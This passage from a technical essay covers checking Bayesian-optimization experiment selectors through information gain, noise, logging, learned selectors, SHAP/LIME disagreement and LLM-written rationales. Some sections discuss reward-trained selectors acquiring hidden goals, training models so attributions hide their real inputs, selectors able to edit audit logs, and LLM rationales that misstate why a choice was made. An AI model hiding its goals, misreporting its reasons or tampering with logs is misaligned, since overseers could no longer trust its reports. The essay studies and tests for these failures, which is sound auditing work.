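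The chemist can also ask whether any trade-off between yield and information would justify choosing C. Suppose she values one nat of information at *w* points of yield. A, B and C are then worth 80 + 0.35*w*, 70 + 1.15*w* and 60 + 0.35*w*. A is best if *w* is below about 12, and B is best above that. C is never best, because B has both a higher predicted yield and a higher information gain. The rule chose C because it rewards σ without regard to noise.

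The comparison should use the unknown that the chemist cares about. B again gives far more information than C about which setting is best, but A gives the most information about how high the best yield is. If she doesn't specify the unknown, someone defending a proposal can choose whichever one makes it look good.

### Third check: separate noise from model uncertainty

The second check depends on the noise level *s*, which software often handles crudely. Suppose the surrogate assumes that repeats scatter by 2 points everywhere. C's information gain is then ½ ln 17 = 1.42, and C appears to be the most informative of the three. The chemist would not detect the error by comparing gains, because she would be using the same wrong noise level as the software.

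Some software reports a σ that includes the noise, so it describes how far the next measurement may fall from the prediction. For A, B and C, this σ is 2.8, 6.3 and 11.3. If the acquisition function uses it, C scores highest even at β = 3, with 93.9 points to B's 89.0. The chemist should find out whether the σ on the chart includes the noise before she interprets it.

You can measure *s* directly by repeating an experiment. Estimates from a few repeats are imprecise, but they can be good enough. If five repeats at C scatter by 8 points, the true *s* could be from about 5 to 23. Even at the low end, C's information gain would be only 0.67, well below B's 1.15.

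### Fourth check: follow the run

One odd proposal may not matter. Suppose every measurement comes out exactly as predicted, so that only σ changes. The first three experiments under each rule would be:

| Rule | Experiments | Gain from each | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ + 2σ | A, A, A | 0.35, 0.20, 0.14 | 0.69 |
| μ + 3σ | B, A, A | 1.15, 0.35, 0.20 | 1.70 |
| μ + 6σ | C, B, C | 0.35, 1.15, 0.20 | 1.70 |
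| Largest information gain | B, A, C | 1.15, 0.35, 0.35 | 1.84 |

With β = 6, the software makes a poor first choice but moves on to B in the next round, and after three rounds it has gained 92% of the possible information. With β = 3, it starts with the most informative experiment but gains no more information overall. It gains little throughout only with β = 2. Someone who checked only the first proposal would have rejected β = 6 and approved β = 3.

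In a real campaign, neighbouring settings inform each other, so the chemist needs the σ that the surrogate gave just before each experiment. The gains calculated this way still add up to the total, provided the kernel and the noise level stay the same. The gain per experiment should fall as the model improves, so it is more useful to plot the chosen gain as a share of the best available gain in each round, next to the difference between the chosen and the best predicted yield. If the share stays low while the difference stays small, the software is exploiting. Late in a run, such a plot might show something like the below-average uncertainty that Rodemann and colleagues found in their noisy test.

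The noise level also needs to be tracked. If an instrument deteriorates and *s* at B rises from 2 to 4, B's information gain falls from 1.15 to 0.59. Refitting the surrogate's noise level can also change σ and *s* at the same time, for instance when the surrogate cannot fit a sharp peak and treats it as noise. Occasionally repeating the same reference experiment would show whether the measurement noise has really changed.

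### Measures that need only the settings

All four checks use the surrogate. But *Exploring Exploration in Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures of exploration that use only the list of settings tried, so they work for any selector, including a person or a trained network.

The first is the length of the shortest round trip that visits every tried setting:

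$$\text{OTSD}=\min_{\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lVert x_{\tau(i)}-x_{\tau(i+1)}\rVert$$

Here τ is the order of the visits, and the trip returns to its start. The name stands for "observation traveling salesman distance". Suppose temperature and loading each run from 0 to 1 and the chemist has tried the four corners, so the round trip has a length of 4. Repeating a corner adds nothing to the length, while an experiment in the centre adds 0.41. The measure therefore avoids the fault in Nezami and Anahideh's mean-distance measure. Finding the shortest trip is slow when there are many points, so Papenmeier and colleagues insert each new point where it adds the least length, which gives a trip at most twice as long as the shortest.

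The second measure, observation entropy, estimates how evenly the settings fill the space. It uses the logarithm of the distance between each setting and one of its nearest neighbours, roughly the third nearest after 20 experiments. If the chemist has run a setting four times, that distance is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so she would have to merge repeats before calculating the measure.

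When Papenmeier and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 on test functions, both measures rose as expected. Proposing experiments in batches increased exploration, and restricting the search to a region around good results reduced it. The best-performing rules were rarely at either extreme. On problems with many parameters, Thompson sampling at first spread its experiments more widely than random search did.

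The chemist can also compare her run with random search by drawing the same number of random settings from the allowed range and calculating their round trip. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest treating a longer trip in her run as a warning of too much exploration. If the run first concentrates on some areas and its round trip later approaches the random value, it may have exhausted the promising areas, and it may be time to stop. The raw values depend on the number of parameters and their scaling, so she shouldn't compare them between reactions. For ligands or solvents, she also needs a sensible way to measure the distance between two molecules, and the second measure doesn't work for such choices.

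Spread and information are different. Random search spreads its experiments widely without using anything it has learned. A second run of B would add nothing to the round trip but would still give 0.32 nats. Papenmeier and colleagues define exploration as sampling a region "to learn more about a global optimum", but their measures use only the experiments' locations, so the purpose has to be established another way. The four checks can do this for a fixed formula, but a network without a formula needs behavioural tests as well.

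### What can still mislead

A proposal can pass every check and still be a poor experiment, because the information gain is calculated from the surrogate and will be wrong if the surrogate is wrong. For example, if yields change much faster with temperature than the kernel implies, σ will be too small between the measured temperatures, and the best experiments will look uninformative.

Bad data can have the same effect. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language-model agent sets up and supervises campaigns, while ordinary Bayesian optimization proposes most of the experiments. In one campaign, the system mixed ethanol with a detergent to reach a contact angle of 65°, the angle at which a droplet meets a surface. The script recorded every failed experiment as 180°, the worst possible value. When the optimizer proposed 60% ethanol, which the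 equipment could not prepare, the surrogate received 180°, and the next eight proposals all stayed below 20% ethanol.

Later, after the agent corrected the ethanol limit, a shifted lamp caused two measurements to fail at 30–36% ethanol, close to the best results so far. The script entered 180° for these as well. Recomputing the later proposals from the log should still have reproduced them, because the log contained the false values. The surrogate's σ would also have been low near the failed points, as if they had been measured successfully. The agent eventually recognized the problem and started again with the 18 valid results, treating any further failures as missing data. The best angle then reached 68.1°, and a final experiment that the agent chose itself gave 67.8°.

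The objective can be wrong even when the data are accurate. In another of Möller and colleagues' campaigns, the optimizer searched a library of light-emitting molecules using an inexpensive calculation of an energy gap. The calculation ranked the molecules well but failed to reproduce the inverted gaps that made them interesting. Every experiment in such a campaign may provide information, but about the calculation. In the X-ray experiments, the scientist noticed that the measurements were drifting towards one of two packing patterns in the film. The agents traced this to a bias in the acquisition function, which a recomputation would have reproduced.

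Constraints can change the best available information gain. If someone removes B from the list of candidates, C has the highest remaining gain, and its share of the best available gain rises from 30% to 100%. There may be a good reason to exclude B, such as a missing reagent, but the chemist can judge it only if she knows about the exclusion. Software can also shorten the list by itself. When the number of combinations exceeds a limit, Möller and colleagues' system considers only a sample of them, so the final list can change between rounds even if the search space stays the same.

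Finally, the software may stop on a lower peak of the score. Cheng and colleagues give this as one reason why two mathematically equivalent rules sometimes chose different experiments. The chemist can repeat the search from many starting points and check whether any result beats the logged proposal. Other influences can more easily affect the choice when scores are nearly tied. At β = 5, B and C both score 100, so the tie-breaking rule decides between an experiment worth 1.15 nats and one worth 0.35. A selector that always broke such ties in favour of one supplier's ligands would pass the recomputation every time, and the bias would show only in the pattern over many ties.

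### What the laboratory has to record

Laboratories usually keep the settings and the results, which is too little for these checks. The table lists what else they need:

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Results available at the time, with failures marked as missing | Refit the surrogate as it was |
| Kernel settings, noise estimate and software version | Recompute μ, σ and *s* |
| Acquisition function and β, with the time of every change | Recompute the scores |
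| Full list of candidates, and exclusions with reasons | Find the best available gain |
| Random seed, starting points and tie-breaking rule | Repeat the search for the highest score |
| Proposed settings and the settings actually run | Detect substitutions and rounding |
| Decisions to overrule, with the person and the reason | Tell the chemist's choices from the software's |

Current systems record part of the information required for this check. For each model-based proposal, Möller and colleagues' system stores the random seed, the type of surrogate, the acquisition function and its value, and the predicted mean and uncertainty. These entries describe only the chosen experiment, so an auditor has to refit the surrogate to compare that experiment with the alternatives. The entry for the surrogate's type doesn't include the fitted kernel settings.

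*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out minimum requirements for recording the experimental side. Each measurement should carry its units, calibration version and sampling time, and be marked if it is missing or out of date. The log should keep the proposal, the safety decision, the command and the device's response as separate events, and record any operator intervention. It should also label each failed run with its first cause, such as a wrong proposal, a device fault or a safety block. In the contact-angle campaign, a device-fault label on the two failed measurements would have made it easier to keep the false 180° values out of the surrogate. Most of this framework is still a proposal. Basic logging of commands and device events exists, but Zhang and colleagues have not yet validated a complete replay.

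A record made afterwards is a poor substitute for one made at the time. Luthra and colleagues cite a study of microscope logs in which researchers could not fully recover the reasons for past decisions from the instrument's actions alone.

The log can also be incomplete or altered. In Möller and colleagues' system, a failure to write to the audit log does not stop the operation by default, so an experiment can run without being logged. Zhang and colleagues note that their software only adds entries, but a user with full access to the database could still change old ones. They recommend access controls and storage that reveals tampering. If the audit is meant to check whether a selector does what its developers say it does, the selector should not have permission to edit the log.

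## Checking a learned selector

How much a chemist can check in a learned selector depends on which part of the optimizer the network replaces.

### Where the network sits

HL-MBO, the system that Luna Gutierrez and colleagues built for fusion experiments, trains only the surrogate and keeps expected improvement as its scoring rule.

MetaBO does the reverse, keeping an ordinary Gaussian process and training a network to replace the acquisition function (Volpp, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2019, *Meta-Learning Acquisition Functions for Transfer Learning in Bayesian Optimization*). For each candidate, the network takes μ, σ, the settings, the current round and the total budget, and returns a score.

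In *End-to-End Meta-Bayesian Optimisation with Transformer Neural Processes*, Maraval, Grosnit and colleagues (2023) replace both the Gaussian process and the acquisition function with a single network, the neural acquisition process (NAP). The network takes the past settings and results, the current round, the budget and a candidate setting, and returns a score for that candidate.

| | HL-MBO | MetaBO | NAP |
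|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean and uncertainty | From the network | From the Gaussian process | From a separate output next to the score |
| Recomputing the score | With a calculator, from μ and σ | Only by running the network again | Only by running the network again |
| Shapley values for the score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How μ and σ affect the score | Known formula | Change one and rerun the network | No μ or σ to change |

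MetaBO's network takes the settings as input, so it can favour 95 °C whatever μ and σ are. Volpp and colleagues also trained a version without the settings, so that one network could handle problems with three, four or five parameters. For a given round and budget, that version's score depends only on μ and σ, so a chemist could see the whole rule by plotting the score against them. On functions with no particular structure, this version did at least as well as expected improvement.

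NAP's reward is the best result so far, which gives the network little to learn from. In 100 random experiments, only about five set a new record. Maraval and colleagues therefore also train the network to predict results. The prediction and the score share most of the network, but the score need not follow from the prediction, so a chart of predicted yields may not explain the proposal. For NAP, it is better to ask which past experiments led to the proposal. The score doesn't depend on the order of the experiments or on the other candidates, so a chemist can delete one result, rerun the network, and see how much the proposal's score changes.

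Learned scores can perform better than fixed ones. On tasks that resembled its training tasks, MetaBO beat expected improvement by a wide margin. In *IQS-BO*, Geminiani and Klein (2026) trained a network to predict the best of a set of candidates. With the same Gaussian process and candidates, the network outperformed six standard acquisition functions overall. But when they trained it on a narrower range of functions, the confidence bound did better. Before giving up a readable formula, a laboratory should therefore check that the network improves results on the laboratory's own kind of problem.

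### Choosing laser pulses for fusion

In inertial confinement fusion, lasers compress and heat a pellet of deuterium and tritium until the nuclei fuse. Five critical parameters control the shape of the laser pulse, and the energy yield is highly sensitive to that shape. A facility typically fires only 5 to 10 shots a day, on a few days a year.

Four AI researchers and four fusion physicists developed HL-MBO together. It works like this:

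1. The surrogate, a transformer neural process, trains on related earlier tasks. Given a few results from a new task, it predicts the rest without further training.
2. As in CoExBO, the software learns the experts' preferences from comparisons of pairs. Here the pairs come only from ranges of settings that the physicists consider promising, and two of them judged 100 pairs in about an hour.
3. In each round, HL-MBO uses expected improvement to propose two shots, one from the surrogate alone and one that also reflects the preferences.
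4. The physicists see explanations of both, choose one, and add its result to the data.

A round takes about 20 seconds, including the explanations. The physicists' preferences fade faster than in CoExBO's original tests because the decay constant γ is 0.1 instead of 0.01. Their weight is at most 38% in round 4 and 9% in round 10, which suits a campaign of ten shots.

The explanations use heat maps to show the predicted yield, its uncertainty and the score over two influential parameters, foot power and picket power. They use bar charts to divide the same three quantities among all five parameters. Each bar chart has one version from SHAP, a software package that estimates Shapley values, and one from another method, LIME. The physicists used the bar charts to check whether a proposed pulse matched what they knew about the effect of each laser parameter, and they accepted or overrode shots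 on that basis.

Luna Gutierrez and colleagues used simulations rather than real shots for their tests. They ran 50,000 pulse shapes through a physics simulator and created different tasks by changing the equation of state, which affects how shock waves travel through the fuel. They trained on two versions of the simulator, validated on a third and tested on a fourth. Each method ran only five times. Starting from one known result, HL-MBO reached the optimum in 4 samples, while the other methods, including CoExBO and NAP, needed 9. The paper reports this as a 44% improvement in sample efficiency, but going from 9 samples to 4 is a 56% reduction.

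HL-MBO also did best on five other benchmarks covering machine-learning settings, molecules and superconductors. In these, a simulated expert with noisy knowledge of the true results chose between the candidates without looking at an explanation, so the explanations cannot have contributed to these results. The fusion test didn't compare choices made with and without explanations. The results are good evidence for the trained surrogate and the preferences, but they don't show whether the bar charts helped anyone choose.

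The σ in HL-MBO differs slightly in meaning from a Gaussian process's σ, because it can be small in a region nobody has measured if the training tasks agreed there. In the fusion test, that agreement would be between two versions of one simulator. Anyone using such a surrogate should separately check the distance to the nearest real experiment.

### How LIME differs from Shapley values

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It explains a model near one point by fitting a simpler one there:

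1. Change the proposed settings at random to get many variations.
2. Compute the model's output for each variation.
3. Give more weight to variations close to the proposal.
4. Fit a simple model, such as a straight-line formula, to the weighted outputs.
5. Report its coefficients as the attributions.

The coefficients describe the simple model, so, as *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out, users also need to know how well it approximates the original model near the proposal.

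Suppose temperature *T* can range from 0 to 150 °C and catalyst loading *L* from 0 to 10 mol%, and the score is

$$80 - 0.01\,(T-100)^2 + L$$

The software proposes 100 °C and 10 mol%, where the score is 90. Over the whole range, the temperature term averages −25 and the loading term averages 5. The Shapley values are therefore +25 for temperature and +5 for loading, which makes temperature the more important input. If LIME is fitted only to settings close to the proposal, it gives temperature no importance. The temperature coefficient is zero because the score falls equally on both sides of 100 °C, while the loading coefficient is +1 per mol%.

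Both charts are correct. The Shapley values compare the proposal with an average setting, while LIME shows the effect of a small change. They will often disagree like this in Bayesian optimization, because the software proposes the point with the highest score. Unless that point is on the edge of the range, a smooth score is flat there in every direction, so a sufficiently local LIME chart would show almost no effect.

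The result then depends on how large a neighbourhood LIME uses. If LIME weighted the whole temperature range equally, the coefficient in this example would be +0.5 per °C. A chemist would conclude that she should raise the temperature, although 100 °C is already the best value.

### When the charts disagree

Luna Gutierrez and colleagues describe the differences between SHAP and LIME as "complementary perspectives on the model's reasoning". They write that seeing both lets experts identify the influential parameters more confidently. The example above supports the first claim, provided the expert knows what each method measures, but not the second, because the two charts show different quantities and so neither confirms the other.

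*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement between attribution methods is informative only if they use the same definition of a contribution, the same point of comparison and the same way of varying the inputs, which SHAP and LIME usually don't. The paper advises users to check that both methods explain the same output and treat the parameters in the same way before drawing any conclusion from a disagreement.

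Such conflicts are common. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of data scientists said they ran into them in their daily work. The same study compared six methods on four benchmarks and, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods widely treated as interchangeable. It is also theoretically impossible for any attribution method to meet all of a short list of intuitive requirements, including that the shares add up and that they reflect the model's behaviour.

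*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that their explanations disagree less. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement between two charts would then be weaker evidence that either is right, because it would partly reflect the training.

A single method can also give unstable results. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, replaced exact ages with age bands in the data for a classifier. At most 5.8% of the predicted classes changed, but in 45% to 94% of cases the SHAP values changed considerably while the predicted class stayed the same. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when Patel ran it again on the same case. The order of importance hardly changed, so a ranking is safer to use than the individual scores. A laboratory can do the same checks by running LIME several times on one proposal,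 or by entering temperature once as a number and once as low, medium or high.

Showing more charts makes it easier to find one that looks right. HL-MBO shows six charts for each candidate, since it explains three quantities with two methods each. Suppose a physicist expects one of the five laser parameters to matter most, but the charts are independent noise. That parameter would still rank first in at least one chart 74% of the time. She could avoid this problem by deciding, before looking, which chart to use and what it should show.

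Attributions can also miss the real reason for a choice. MetaBO and NAP use the round and the budget as inputs, but a chart that divides the score between temperature and loading leaves both out. If the network proposed a safe experiment because only one round was left, the chart would still show only the contributions of temperature and loading. Someone who controls a model can even train it so that SHAP or LIME attributes its decisions to harmless inputs and hides the input that they actually depend on.

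### Trained for reward

Even a perfect attribution doesn't show what goal the scores serve. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues discuss this problem for AI in general in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain data and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals of its own. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A classifier trained to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but artificially counting one class double would give it one.

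Training for reward can produce unwanted goals in two ways. The reward may fail to capture what people want, or the system may learn a goal that only happens to match the reward during training. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the second with a video game in which an agent earned a reward for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

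LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) warns that systems trained to imitate people and optimize outcomes can become goal-directed unnoticed. The paper it announces, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), gives a formal safety argument for the predictor in Scientist AI. The argument requires that the effects of using a prediction never serve as a reward in training. In this design, goals belong in separate software, which *AI Safety* (2026) describes as a scaffold that receives a goal and proposes actions, while the predictor estimates their consequences.

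HL-MBO has a similar division, since a network makes the predictions and a written formula supplies the goal. MetaBO and NAP do not, because their reward depends on the results of experiments they selected. This matters for Scientist AI because Bengio and colleagues also want to use its predictions to design experiments. If developers used reward to train the part that picks experiments, that selector could have goals even though the predictor has none. Developers could then no longer assume that the selector chose an experiment to provide information.

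A network that only chooses reaction temperatures poses little danger. Bengio and colleagues think that narrow systems with few possible actions, such as one that operates a drug-discovery robot, might be safe enough. But a learned selector is convenient for studying the question, because researchers can rerun it thousands of times and calculate what an information seeker would have done.

### Seeking information for the sake of yield

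A selector trained for reward may still gather information when doing so leads to reward later. Volpp and colleagues showed this with a family of one-parameter functions. Each has a broad bump at 0.2 and a narrow, much higher peak somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9. The height of the bump equals the position of the peak, so if the bump is 0.75 high, the peak is at 0.75. MetaBO learned to measure near 0.2 first, where the result is never good, and to measure at the peak next.

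Someone using the checks for fixed rules would misjudge that first experiment. Before any data, the Gaussian process gives the same μ and σ everywhere, so the information-gain formula gives every setting the same score. The experiment at 0.2 is informative only to someone who knows how the bump and the peak are related, and the network's weights encode that relationship. A chemist who sees a strange first proposal from a learned selector should ask what its training tasks had in common.

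If the relation no longer held in a new task, the network would probably still measure at 0.2 first, just as the game agent ran to the end of the level. Volpp and colleagues tested MetaBO outside its training range on the task of balancing a motor-driven pendulum. They trained it on simulated pendulums with masses and lengths between 75% and 125% of the real pendulum's. On pendulums with about half the real mass and length, it failed to reach the target within 30 experiments.

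A selector can also explore without being explicitly designed to gain information. Geminiani and Klein's network was trained only to identify the best candidate, and its basic form receives no estimate of uncertainty. But when there are few results, the best candidate could be almost anywhere, so the network often picks unexplored settings early on, as a selector built to explore would.

Developers can also build the selector's intended goal into its training objective. *Amortized Acquisition Optimization for Bayesian Optimization with Variational Mutual Information* (2026) trains a selector on a sum of predicted value and estimated information gain. A chemist then knows what the developers intended, but she still has to test the trained selector, because the information term is an approximation and the network may put too much weight on either term.

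### Four candidates that cannot settle it

Watching a selector at work may not show what it is after. Take four made-up candidates for which repeats scatter by 2 points:

| Candidate | μ | σ | Information gain | μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 78 | 8 | 1.42 | 94 |
| F | 72 | 6 | 1.15 | 84 |
| G | 66 | 4 | 0.80 | 74 |
| H | 60 | 2 | 0.35 | 64 |

A selector whose only goal is information about the reaction ranks them E, F, G, H. A selector whose only goal is a high yield ranks them the same way, and so does any rule whose score rises with both μ and σ. The chemist therefore can't tell these goals apart by watching the selector choose among these four, however many choices it makes.

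Now suppose that repeats at E scatter by 16 points instead of 2. E's information gain drops to 0.11, the lowest of the four, while its predicted yield is unchanged. The information seeker now picks F and the yield seeker still picks E, so this one change distinguishes them better than many ordinary rounds would.

### Changing one thing at a time

The following tests illustrate this idea. Their responses are calculated, not taken from any of the papers above. The information seeker scores candidates by information gain about the whole reaction. The yield seeker's only objective is the best true yield found, so with one experiment left it uses expected improvement. The best yield so far is 79%.

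| Change | Information seeker | Yield seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Raise σ from 6 to 12 at a candidate with μ = 30 | Score rises from 1.15 to 1.81 | Score stays at about 0 |
| Raise the noise from 2 to 6 at a candidate with μ = 70, σ = 6 | Score falls from 1.15 to 0.35 | Score stays at 0.18 |
| Offer a repeat at a poor setting where σ = 5.7 and the noise is 8 | Still worth 0.20, so it accepts if nothing better is on offer | Rejects it |
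| Cut the remaining budget from ten experiments to one | Same choice | Stops exploring for the sake of later rounds |
| Mirror all past results around the assumed yield, so that 70% becomes 30% | Same choice | Usually a different choice |

The σ test has to use a candidate with a poor predicted yield. At μ = 70, the same increase in σ would raise the yield seeker's score from 0.18 to 1.57, and both selectors would appear to reward uncertainty.

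Offering a repeat of the best setting can distinguish between two kinds of selector that seek high yield. A selector rewarded for the yield of every experiment has reason to run that setting again, while one rewarded only for the best result so far, as in NAP, gains nothing from the repeat.

The mirror test comes closest to checking for a goal as Bengio and colleagues define it. Someone who only wants to know how the reaction behaves has no reason to prefer high yields to low ones, and for a fixed kernel the mirrored data give the same σ. A selector that changes its choice when the data are mirrored therefore treats high and low yields differently.

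A selector that seeks information about the best setting, as entropy search does, falls between the two columns. It would also ignore σ at μ = 30 and change its choice when the data are mirrored. The budget test is more useful here because this selector values information about the best setting equally in the first and last rounds, so its behaviour should not change with the budget. But expected improvement also ignores the budget, as does the training objective of Geminiani and Klein's network. A change in behaviour is therefore evidence against a pure information seeker, but the lack of a change is only weak evidence for one.

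Not every test works on every system. In MetaBO, the tester can change σ or the budget directly. Noise is not among its inputs, so at fixed μ and σ, changing the noise cannot change its score. Like the confidence bound, MetaBO could propose an experiment whose outcome is uncertain but would provide little information, unless it learned in training which settings are noisy. NAP has no σ to raise, so the tester has to delete experiments near the candidate instead, which may also change the predicted yield. For the noise test, she has to add repeats that scatter more widely.

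The changes can also create situations that never occurred in training. In MetaBO's training, the round number always rose with the number of results, so if a tester enters five results and the final round number, the output may be meaningless. It is safer to compare rounds from real campaigns that differ mainly in the quantity of interest, or to train the network with several budgets from the start.

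### Fitting a formula to the network

Another way to describe a network is to find the simple formula that best reproduces its choices. Geminiani and Klein did this for 2,400 sets of past results. They fitted a separate Gaussian process to each set and found the weight *w* for which μ + *w*σ best matched the network's proposals. After 10 results, *w* was 0.56, so a point of uncertainty counted about half as much as a point of predicted value. After 100 results, it was 0.04, which is almost pure exploitation. They also fitted the formula to the candidates that were actually best, and the weight fell similarly.

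This gives a chemist a short summary of how the network behaves but doesn't explain how it works, since the network never received σ. The 2,400 sets also came from runs of ordinary Bayesian optimization, and the network's own choices could lead to different situations.

The cases a formula fits badly can be more informative than the ones it fits well. In *Inverse Bayesian Optimization*, Sandholtz, Miyamoto and colleagues (2021) used the same approach on people. They fitted three standard acquisition functions to the moves of 28 volunteers, who each searched for a hidden target on a screen for at least 228 rounds. For many volunteers, none of the three fitted well, because these people explored more than the formulas allowed. The researchers then used the pattern of errors to build a better formula.

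With a network, the chemist can also compare its scores with the formula's for any number of candidates. The scale of the scores is arbitrary, so the fit should allow for stretching and shifting. The chemist can then plot the errors against temperature, ligand, supplier or round. For MetaBO's first experiment at 0.2, the formula scores all settings equally but the network scores one clearly higher, so something other than μ and σ decided the choice.

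A good fit on average is much weaker evidence. Suppose a network scores 1,000 candidates by μ + 2σ but adds 20 points for one supplier's ligands, which appear in ten of them. If the rest of the score varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, μ + 2σ alone explains about 96% of the variation between candidates. But only the top score matters, and if the scores follow a normal curve, one of those ten candidates would have the top score in about two rounds out of three. To find such a bonus, the chemist should compare the formula's first choice with the network's in each round and look for what the mismatches have in common.

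Behaviour that occurs only in rare situations is harder to find. If the formula's first choice matches the network's in all 300 rounds that a laboratory tests, mismatches could still occur in up to 1% of rounds, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to rounds like those tested. If the network adds its bonus only when a particular solvent is available, and no test round included that solvent, more rounds of the same kind would not reveal the bonus.

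## When a language model picks the experiment and states the reason

Some newer optimizers use a large language model to choose the next experiment and write a reason for the choice. A chemist can read the reason without knowing statistics, but there is no guarantee that it describes how the model made the choice.

The language model's job determines what a scientist can check. The simplest job is to put a computed explanation into words, as GPT-4 did with tuning rules in the egg-cooking study. The numbers exist before the text, so she can compare the two. If temperature contributes +14 to a score through the predicted mean and −2 through uncertainty, a sentence that attributes the chosen temperature to exploration is wrong. In other systems, the language model picks the acquisition function, which then determines the experiment. The language model can also propose the experiment itself or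 select it from a short list, in which case the choice may not be based on a score.

### BORA's running commentary

Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)*, combine ordinary Bayesian optimization with GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive language model. It steps in mainly when progress stalls:

1. The user describes the experiment, its parameters and its constraints. From this description, the language model proposes five first experiments.
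2. A Gaussian process and expected improvement take over.
3. The software watches for a plateau, a run of steps in which no step raises the best result by 5%. With ten parameters, the run is initially seven steps long.
4. At a plateau, the software averages σ over 5,000 fixed random settings. If the average is above half of the highest σ seen so far, the language model proposes experiments of its own. Between 30% and 50%, it picks two of five candidates from the optimizer. Below 30%, the optimizer continues alone.
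5. The results of the language model's proposals determine how soon it gets another turn.

Suppose the language model's best proposal reaches only half of the best result so far. It scores 0.38 out of 1, the software's trust value for the language model falls from 0.9 to 0.64, and the required plateau grows from 7 steps to 11. A proposal that sets a new record scores 1, even if the reason given for it was wrong.

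Each time the language model steps in, it writes a comment of about 200 words on the progress so far, then lists its hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a name, a rationale, a confidence level (high, medium or low) and one experiment to test it. At the end of the run, it writes a report on how its hypotheses changed.

The prompts that Cissé and colleagues print contain the past results, the earlier comments and, where relevant, the five candidates. They don't contain μ, σ or the acquisition scores, so any remark the language model makes about uncertainty is a guess from the past results. When the model picks from the optimizer's candidates, it is also instructed to give hypotheses that maximize the result. This encourages it to argue that its pick will give a good result, even if the optimizer offered that candidate because of its σ.

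In one solar panel simulation, the best energy output so far had come from a 20 kW system. The language model picked two candidates with capacities of 1.6 and 2.8 kW and described the second as a test of "increased capacity". Output normally rises with capacity, so neither was likely to beat the record. They may have been useful for exploration, but the model's comment included no figure to show this.

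Another comment comes from a search for a chemical mixture that produces hydrogen quickly under light. The language model proposed adding SDS, a detergent, because it might disperse the catalyst better and so raise the rate. Two earlier experiments in the same prompt suggest otherwise:

| | L-cysteine (mL) | SDS (mL) | Hydrogen rate (µmol/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 16 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.81 |
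| Experiment 18 | 1.5 | 0 | 12.62 |
| Proposal | 1.0 | 0.5 | Not yet measured |

All other ingredients were the same in the three mixtures. A mixture with half the SDS could behave differently, but a chemist would expect the rationale to address experiment 16, which it doesn't mention.

Cissé and colleagues tested BORA on two mathematical functions and four simulated practical tasks, with ten runs of each. The hydrogen task used a model fitted to 1,119 real measurements in place of laboratory experiments. On that task, BORA's cumulative regret (its total shortfall from the best possible result) was 47% lower than ColaBO's, which uses one fixed guess about the optimum. Across all six tasks, BORA was significantly better than HypBO, a method with fixed hypotheses, but its advantage over ColaBO was not significant. The language model alone started well but then stagnated, and BORA's best hydrogen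 rate was up to 67% higher than the language model's.

These results show that the proposals were useful. Cissé and colleagues did not test whether the comments explained the proposals or helped readers make better decisions. They also warn that the language model's reasoning can differ considerably between runs with identical prompts.

### Reasoning BO and its stored notes

The language model has a narrower choice in *Reasoning BO* (Yang, Ge and colleagues, 2025). It suggests the starting points, but in each later round the optimizer generates five candidates and the language model selects three. Yang and colleagues restrict it this way to limit invented suggestions and the use of memorized test results.

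The language model receives the experiment's description, the past results, its earlier insights and the new candidates. It returns a comment and several hypotheses, each with a rationale and a confidence level. Other language-model agents extract notes from its reasoning, check them with tools such as web searches and code, and store them for later rounds. The checks can catch a false statement about chemistry, but they can't show that a true statement was the reason for a choice.

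According to the comment in a sample printed by Yang and colleagues, the highest yield came at 0.057 mol/L and 90 °C, and the first hypothesis builds on this with high confidence. The third hypothesis assumes the opposite, that the highest yield came at high concentration and elevated temperature, and proposes 0.153 mol/L and 110 °C. A chemist could find the error by sorting the results by yield.

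Like the BORA tests, the experiments measure how well the system optimizes. For one reaction, a direct arylation, the paper's main text reports a final yield of 94.4%, compared with 76.6% for ordinary Bayesian optimization, while the abstract reports 60.7% and 25.2%. The stored notes helped on the two reactions in a separate test but slowed the search on a mathematical function. Yang and colleagues don't report a test of whether the rationales match what determined the selections.

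### Choosing the formula

Ngo, Phan-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Acquisition Selection for Bayesian Optimization with Large Language Models*, leave the experiment to a formula. In their method, LMABO, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash in the main tests) picks one of 12 acquisition functions in every round. It sees a short summary of the run:

- the number of parameters, of experiments done and of experiments left
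- the best result and the range of results
- the distance from the last experiment to its nearest neighbour
- the surrogate's length scales and the overall size of the variation it expects

The summary contains no candidates, so the stated reason can only be about the rule. In one run, with 21 experiments left, the language model picked Thompson sampling. It said that two other rules had failed to improve the result, that the length scales had become much shorter, and that the last experiment was very close to an earlier one. The summaries confirm the last two points, as the average length scale had fallen from about 155 to 1.8 and the distance between the two experiments was 0.20.

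Even so, a rule picked for exploration may not propose an exploratory experiment. Given candidates A (μ = 78, σ = 3) and B (μ = 66, σ = 10) from the first example, Thompson sampling usually proposes A, the less uncertain one. If the software records which rule it used, the chemist can check the experiment as with any fixed formula.

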